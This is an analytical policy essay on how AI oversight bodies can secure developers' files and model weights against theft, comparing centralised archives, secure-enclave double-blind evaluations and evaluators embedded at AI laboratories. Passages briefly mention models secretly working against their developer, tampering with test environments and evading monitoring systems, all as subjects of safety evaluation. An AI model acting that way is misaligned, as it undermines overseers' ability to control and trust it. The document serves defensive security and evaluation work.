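The usual standard for classifying information excludes much of what an AI overseer might want to protect. The government must own, produce or control the information, and its release must be likely to damage national security. CAISI's comparison of how five models help with biological weapons could easily qualify, but a company's filing might not, even if there is a copy on a government server. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition, so they can't classify a training method just because a rival would profit from it. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified.

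The rule also depends on someone noticing the connection. An overseer with ten documents from each of five companies has 1,225 possible pairs to compare, and no official will check them all. A thief who copies all fifty can look for connections at leisure, or have an AI model do it.

Storing each company's files separately is therefore safer than relying on officials to spot dangerous combinations. Analysts could bring the files together in a classified room when they need to compare them. But a classified comparison is hard to share, even with the companies that need to fix the problems it describes.

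### Why a bigger collection attracts better thieves

So far the overseer's 5% risk has been fixed, as if thefts happened at random, but thieves choose their targets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, models this choice for financial firms that all rely on one AI model. Its numbers are illustrative, but its reasoning also fits an overseer that holds many companies' files.

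Their attacker can strike either one ordinary target or a shared target whose value grows with the number of firms that depend on it. If the attacker values the damage in the same units as the costs, the shared target becomes the better choice when the number of firms exceeds

*K* = (*C* + *P* − *c* + *v*) / *m*

Here *C* is the cost of attacking the shared target, *P* the expected punishment for doing so, *c* the cost of attacking an ordinary target, *v* the value of an ordinary target, and *m* the value the shared target yields per firm.

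Suppose each laboratory's file is worth 10 units to a thief wherever it is stored. Breaking into a laboratory costs 4 units. Breaking into the overseer costs 12, plus 8 for the risk of retaliation by a government. The overseer is the better target once it holds files from more than (12 + 8 − 4 + 10) / 10 = 2.6 laboratories, which in practice means three. If it holds files from five, the thief nets 30 units there and 6 at a laboratory. The cost of breaking into the overseer would then have to rise from 12 to 36, nine times the cost at a laboratory, before the thief stopped preferring it.

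That is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes the attacker can strike only once. A large intelligence service could attack all five laboratories for 5 × 4 = 20 units, the same as attacking the overseer in this example. For such an attacker, the overseer only has to be harder to rob than the five laboratories combined. But an attacker that cares little about cost or retaliation would prefer the overseer as soon as it held two companies' files.

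Nagaraj and Lee also let the attacker decide how hard to try, and find that effort grows in proportion to the number of firms, up to a maximum. If an overseer's risk of a breach grew in the same way, from 1% when it held one laboratory's file to 5% when it held five, the expected number of companies exposed through it would rise 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25.

Past incidents may be a poor guide to this risk, because most attacks are by criminals looking for easy victims, and the attackers who would go for the best-defended central target are rare. An overseer may have a clean record only because none of these rarer attackers has targeted it yet.

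An overseer can also misjudge what thieves want. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) studied a defender who protected American airports by number of departures, while the attacker chose targets by city population. This mismatch reduced a measure of the defence's benefit, averaged over defending one to ten airports against a single attack, from 11% to about 5%. An institute that guarded its pathogen transcripts but not its list of who holds which credentials would make the same mistake.

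Publicity might also influence which target thieves choose. *Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers own reward processes* (2013) reports, without endorsing, a theoretical suggestion that well-protected targets should advertise their security and weak ones should hide their weakness. If the strong overseers followed that advice, thieves could reasonably suspect that the silent ones were weak.

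### Who pays for the overseer's security

A theft from an overseer would mostly harm the companies, so the overseer has less reason to prevent it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that connected firms similarly each spend too little on prevention, and that a firm's shortfall grows with the harm the firm can cause the others.

In a 2002 model, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, for the kinds of breach they analysed, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on prevention. Suppose a theft would cost each of the five laboratories $100 million and cost the overseer $10 million in repairs and embarrassment. If the annual risk of theft is 5%, the total expected loss is $25.5 million a year, which would justify spending up to about $9.4 million. An overseer that counted only its own loss would spend at most about $184,000, less than the assumed cost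 of one security analyst.

Public bodies don't base decisions only on their own losses, and ministers would probably demand more after a theft. But the breach did not hurt Mercor's business very badly. The company lost Meta as a customer, yet by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

### One archive or many

Spreading the files among several authorities is no safer than keeping them in one archive if every authority gets a full copy. Suppose each of the EU's 27 member states had one authority with a complete set and a 5% yearly risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. In practice, the EU's AI Office holds most of the material on general-purpose models and passes on only some of it.

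The same problem could arise between countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists 11 members of an international network of testing institutes and thinks testers may need the model weights themselves. If all 11 held a copy and each had an independent 5% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 43%. Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at a few heavily secured sites. This would require far fewer copies.

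Dividing the files is different from copying them. The next table again uses invented risks and counts only thefts from overseers. Each office has a 5% risk of theft, and in the last two rows, 4 percentage points of that come from a supplier that all the offices share.

| Arrangement | At least one company's file stolen | All five stolen | Average number stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One archive with all five files | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
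| 27 authorities with full copies | 75% | 75% | 3.75 |
| Five offices with one company's file each | 23% | 3 in ten million | 0.25 |
| Two offices, and a thief must rob both to read anything | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.01 |
| 27 full copies, shared supplier | 28% | 28% | 1.38 |
| Five separate offices, shared supplier | 9% | 4% | 0.25 |

Giving each company's file to a different office leaves the average loss unchanged but replaces a small chance of losing everything with a larger chance of losing something. Which is better depends on the material. A thief who wants a frontier model's weights may need only one company's, so five separate stores would be worse than one. Separate stores are much better if the danger comes from reading the files together, as with security plans.

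An overseer could also lower the average loss by keeping encrypted files in one agency and the keys in another, so that a thief would have to break into both. This would slow down every analyst who needed a file, and it would work only if the two agencies didn't share a weakness.

A common supplier has opposite effects on copied and divided files. With 27 full copies, it lowers the chance of a theft, because one possible failure replaces many separate ones and a second theft of the same file would do little further harm. With a file divided among five offices, it removes most of the benefit of dividing, because an attacker could reach all five through a shared service such as cloud email. The chance of losing all five parts rises from almost nothing to 4%. Nagaraj and Lee find something similar in monitoring, where a fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing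 because one forged log can mislead all five.

Having many authorities also makes good security more expensive. A round-the-clock monitoring desk would cost one institute $2.06 million a year, but 27 authorities would need about $56 million a year for one each. Some would go without, and attackers would look for those. Suppose nine authorities would each stop 99% of serious attempts, nine would stop 95% and nine only 91%. A thief who picks an authority at random has a 5% chance of success per attempt, but one who knows which are weakest has a 9% chance.

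Such a thief doesn't need an optimal plan either. *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018) showed that the best way to spread an attack through a network can be extremely hard to compute, but that taking the most rewarding next step each time usually works well. The study assumed that a single authority decides how well to protect each target. Europe's national authorities largely decide on their own protection, so a weak one can stay weak even if it endangers the rest.

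### Weights and documents

Counting companies treats every theft as equally harmful. Suppose instead that stolen weights do 100 units of harm and a stolen security plan does 1, and that a thief who breaks into a laboratory gets both. Five laboratories, each with a 2% annual risk of a break-in, then produce an expected harm of 10.1 units a year. An overseer with a 5% annual risk adds about 0.25 units, or 2%, if it holds only the laboratories' plans. If it also held their weights, it would add about 25 units, more than tripling the total.

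So the increase from 0.10 to 0.35 companies could be a small problem or a very large one, depending on what the overseer holds. The ratio of 100 to 1 is a guess, and a plan that led a thief to the weights would cause far more than 1 unit of harm. The calculation also omits the overseer's own methods for bypassing safeguards.

### What evaluators carry between companies

Secrets can also pass between companies without theft, through the tacit knowledge of shared evaluators that Charnock and colleagues warn about. A tester might learn that one company removes a certain kind of chemistry text from its training data, and months later ask another company whether it has tried this. Her question would give a competitor a useful result that it didn't have to find itself, even though she has shown nobody a document and may not remember where she got the idea.

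When one team tests several companies, material could leak between any two of them, so the number of possible leaks grows faster than the number of companies. Five companies make ten pairs, and ten make 45. Splitting five companies between two teams, with three for one and two for the other, leaves only four pairs. Giving each company its own team leaves none, but then no tester can compare the companies directly.

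Charnock and colleagues list protections from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, separation of duties, records of which files each evaluator opened, and reading rooms that documents cannot leave. They think such measures can probably control the security risks of wider access. Their argument is convincing for files but much less so for ideas, because access records don't show what an evaluator still remembers a year after opening a document.

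Some of this transfer is desirable. If a tester has seen one company's safeguard fail in an unusual way, the public benefits when she checks for the same failure at other companies. An overseer could let staff share safety flaws without naming the company, but forbid them to share anything that makes models better or cheaper. The chemistry example would be hard to classify under that rule, because removing the text might make a model both safer and cheaper to train.

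### What the comparison is worth

The calculations include the harm from an overseer's collection but not the benefit of having it. AISI could report safety gaps in every leading model it had tested only because it tested models from several companies. An overseer that sees every company's work can tell whether a failure is one company's mistake or a weakness in the technology itself, and can warn the other companies.

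Such warnings might even reduce theft. If the laboratories start with a 20% risk each, advice that cuts it to 15.8% offsets the added risk from an overseer at 5%. If they start at 2%, no advice can offset it, because the overseer's risk alone is higher than theirs. When laboratories are already well protected, collecting their files has to be justified by preventing other harms, such as the release of a dangerous model.

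To compare companies, officials often need only test scores and short descriptions of failures. The full security plans could stay with the companies. Secure enclaves, which process data without letting the machine's operator read it, might eventually allow closer comparisons without a central archive.

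## Pilots and expert studies: testing models without taking custody of them

Since 2024, developers and outside evaluators have tried two ways of testing closed models in depth without giving the testers custody of the weights. Some tests ran in a secure enclave, where neither side could read the other's secrets. In others, evaluators worked at the developer's laboratory on its equipment. Both methods protect the weights, but testers still leave with transcripts or what they remember.

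### Testers have secrets too

The main proposals of 2026 would have developers show outsiders more. Charnock and colleagues want deeper access to models, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see documents and interview staff as well. But developers and testers have not agreed on a minimum level of access. Hurel and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice calls for appropriate access without defining what is appropriate, so each test depends on a private negotiation. They also cite research by Stephen Casper and others arguing that testers who see only a model's answers can misjudge what caused them.

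Most of this debate concerns the developer's secrets. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's privacy is just as important, because without it a test's independence and results are hard to trust.

A tester who uses a developer's API sends the developer every question in readable form. Those questions can end up in training data, even by accident, and distort the next model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. A developer can promise to delete the questions, but the tester can't verify that it has. A government institute has another reason to keep its questions secret, because those about biological weapons may reveal what its experts know.

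### The trial with AISI and Anthropic

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for studying data without seeing it, tried a secure enclave with AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied biology questions.

The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public dataset called CAMEL-bio. They stood in for a frontier model and a secret question set, so nobody would have lost anything if the protection had failed. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

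1. Each side put its material on its own server, along with an invented substitute in the same format.
2. A researcher used the substitutes to write the test program, without needing the real material.
3. AISI and Anthropic each reviewed the program and the rules on who would receive the results. Both had to approve.
4. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the program and returned the results to the researcher.
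5. The enclave shut down, which erased whatever was left in it.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a pilot that hid GPT-2's weights from AISI and AISI's test questions from Anthropic. Anthropic could still read AISI's test program, and the researcher testing the model could see its whole architecture. Revealing the architecture was harmless with GPT-2, but most developers of closed models would not accept it.

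Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues report that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest reaching agreement, which would presumably have taken much longer if real secrets had been at stake.

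The trial showed that a government body and a company could jointly control a test, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that it had not shown that either would trust an enclave with something valuable.

### What the guarantees rest on

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into an enclave's chip, which uses them to sign messages that nobody else can forge. As the enclave starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software and produces a signed list of them, called an attestation. Each side checks this list against the fingerprints of the software it agreed to, and releases its secrets only if they match. The chip also encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company's staff cannot read it.

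A user of an enclave has to trust the chip maker, whose lowest layers of software are closed, but not the cloud company, provided the two aren't colluding. The approved software must also be free of flaws that would let data out.

Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by disturbing the chip until it made errors, or by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. An enclave should stop a curious evaluator or a criminal with a stolen password. Relying on one alone would be unwise against a foreign intelligence service that could gain physical access to the machine, because chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack.

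### Google's trial with a closed model

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27 that Google DeepMind had used the method with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google has not published.

AVERI, an auditing institute where Brundage works, tested it with questions that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A government institute has therefore tested a closed model without holding the model's weights or showing the developer its questions.

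The protection was weaker than in theory because Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 report that this required more trust in Google. They also acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because replacing Google's private software with open software would have been too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but a more suspicious tester could not have ruled it out. Using another company's cloud and having someone else verify the attestation would remove part of the problem.

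The enclave also left the model's answers in the tester's custody. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them, so a thief who broke into AVERI might have found both the questions and the answers. An enclave can be set to release only a total score, but then the tester has to rely on an automatic grader and cannot investigate a strange result.

Model size is the main technical obstacle. The trial used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 such chips. Those chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of this traffic could reveal secrets about the model, according to the account of the 2024 trial. Beers and Toner think only engineering work remains before the method can handle the largest models. That looks optimistic, since the timing leak still needs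 research.

Encryption slows the chips by under 5%, so speed matters less than legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues identify these two as the main bottleneck in 2026, as they were in 2024. NIST has also arranged to use OpenMined's software for evaluations, which may give American testers some practice at both.

So far these trials have only asked models questions. The think tank Pour Demain has proposed a design for deeper tests, in which evaluators could record and alter some of a model's internal values inside the enclave. Tinfoil (2026) reports that the design can work with an open-source tool from AISI, but the company sells enclave computing and so has an interest in saying this. Persuading a developer to allow such tests on a frontier model is also harder than demonstrating them.

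Hacking tests would be harder to run inside an enclave. An agent attacking a simulated company needs the whole simulation inside the enclave, and testers often want to change their approach as they watch. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt automatically if a model tampered with its test environment, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But they describe the enclave as taking those fingerprints when the software loads, so it might miss later changes.

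### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators can also work at the developer's office. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring system. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards in use.

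This arrangement helped security but weakened the evaluators' independence. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had removed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic first named Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was to pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that condition.

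In a stronger arrangement that followed in October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to many internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly object to a removal.

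OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI to publish what employees tell it, unless it can establish the facts independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

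In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell criticized the METR arrangement, saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right that six people cannot do a complete audit, but two people found real weaknesses at OpenAI in three weeks, so a small team can be useful if it chooses what to examine.

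Embedding does little to stop evaluators from using what they remember from one company at another. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA, and METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator with an employee's access is also nearly as attractive to a foreign recruiter as an employee.

Government institutes are not parties to these agreements, but they sometimes work closely with developers from outside. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact during critical phases and credits sustained testing with uncovering more complex flaws. An institute could embed its own staff in a laboratory, although the laboratory might not welcome a government official on site.

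### What the RUSI taskforce found

Hurel and colleagues' May 2026 study came from a Google-supported taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, mainly in three online workshops between October and December 2025, and did not cover government regulators.

The resulting framework has seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model, including imitation through mass queries
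- reconstruction of the methods used to build it
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the work has ended

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to compare these risks, and the possible use of a model as a weapon, across different types of access. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to change a model's internals gets the worst ratings overall. Access to evaluation data is among the safest types, but it has a high rating for accidental exposure. That rating matters most to testing institutes, which produce such data.

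The framework then makes developers responsible for all the technical security controls, such as enclaves and credentials that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators share nearly all the procedures and contract terms, including rules for storing transcripts and a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins. Evaluators are not solely responsible for any control. This division suits testing on a developer's servers, but an institute needs its own technical controls for any transcripts it keeps on its computers.

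The table of controls also has no row for manipulation of the model, even though the matrix rates the access that allows it as the most dangerous. Some controls in other rows would help, such as isolating any further training that testers do.

The workshops are good evidence that people who build, test and secure models recognise the same dangers, which is useful when a developer and an evaluator have to write a contract. But the field is small, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 39 independent opinions would be. For example, two people the taskforce thanks, George Balston and Pegah Maham, also helped write the report on Google's enclave trial.

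Expert workshops cannot show how often these threats occur. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some threats as hypothetical, and many of their examples come from ordinary business software or misuse by criminals. The researchers want developers and evaluators to collect data from real tests.

Even good data would take time to become informative. If the risk of theft were 7% per evaluation, CAISI would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing its first 40 evaluations without a theft (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055).

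### Four arrangements compared

The judgements in this table draw on the trials above and on what is known about classified testing. They assume that each arrangement works as intended.

| Arrangement | Security | Depth of testing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on the developer's servers | Weights stay put; the tester holds credentials and transcripts | Usually questions and answers, deeper if the developer builds the tools | The developer can see the questions and sets the time limit |
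| Embedded evaluators | Files and devices can stay at the laboratory; evaluators keep what they remember | Deepest view of training, internal use and company practice | Depends on who pays and who can block publication |
| Secure enclave | Each side's secrets stay hidden from the other; answers may still leave | Fixed question sets on smaller models so far | Strong if the developer does not control the cloud or the verification |
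| Government custody in a classified environment | Well isolated, but may create another copy of the weights | Potentially complete, including tests based on state secrets | The developer cannot watch; the host agency may limit what comes out |

An institute that mainly fears losing a laboratory's secrets should test on the developer's servers by default and use an enclave when its test questions are secret. Embedding is better for checking whether a company follows its own safety rules, because no set of questions can establish that. Custody is the hardest to justify and makes the most sense when testers need both secret knowledge and freedom to experiment, for example with a model that might help design a nuclear weapon.

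It is unclear how often evaluators take custody of models. Trask and colleagues (2026) write that many evaluators need and receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests. They don't name any of these evaluators, and an evaluator can have direct access on the developer's machines without taking custody. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to keep its test questions secret.

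### Whether a developer can influence a test it hosts

If the weights stay at the laboratory, it keeps a lot of control over the testing. It could train its next model on the questions, or supply a better-behaved model than the one it sells. It could also watch which weaknesses the testers were pursuing and prepare its response before they finished.

Several methods tried since 2024 make this harder. Sealed question sets keep the developer from learning what is in the test. Joint approval keeps either side from changing the program once both have agreed to it. The 2024 trial gave both sides a shared log of every action, so neither had to rely on the other's records. An attestation can confirm that the weights in the enclave are the ones the developer said it would supply.

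It cannot confirm that customers will get the same model that was tested. For that, the developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the weights and let someone check it against the model on its servers after release. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped models as a feature for future systems.

Joint approval also lets the developer veto any test it dislikes, and using an enclave does not oblige a company to give testers more than a few days of access. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research, as the EU AI Act already does for the Commission's own tests.

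With enclaves, the Commission might also not need to order a developer to switch off its logs during a test. Switching them off could let a credential thief go unnoticed. If the test questions were in an enclave, the developer could keep monitoring the network around it without being able to read the questions.
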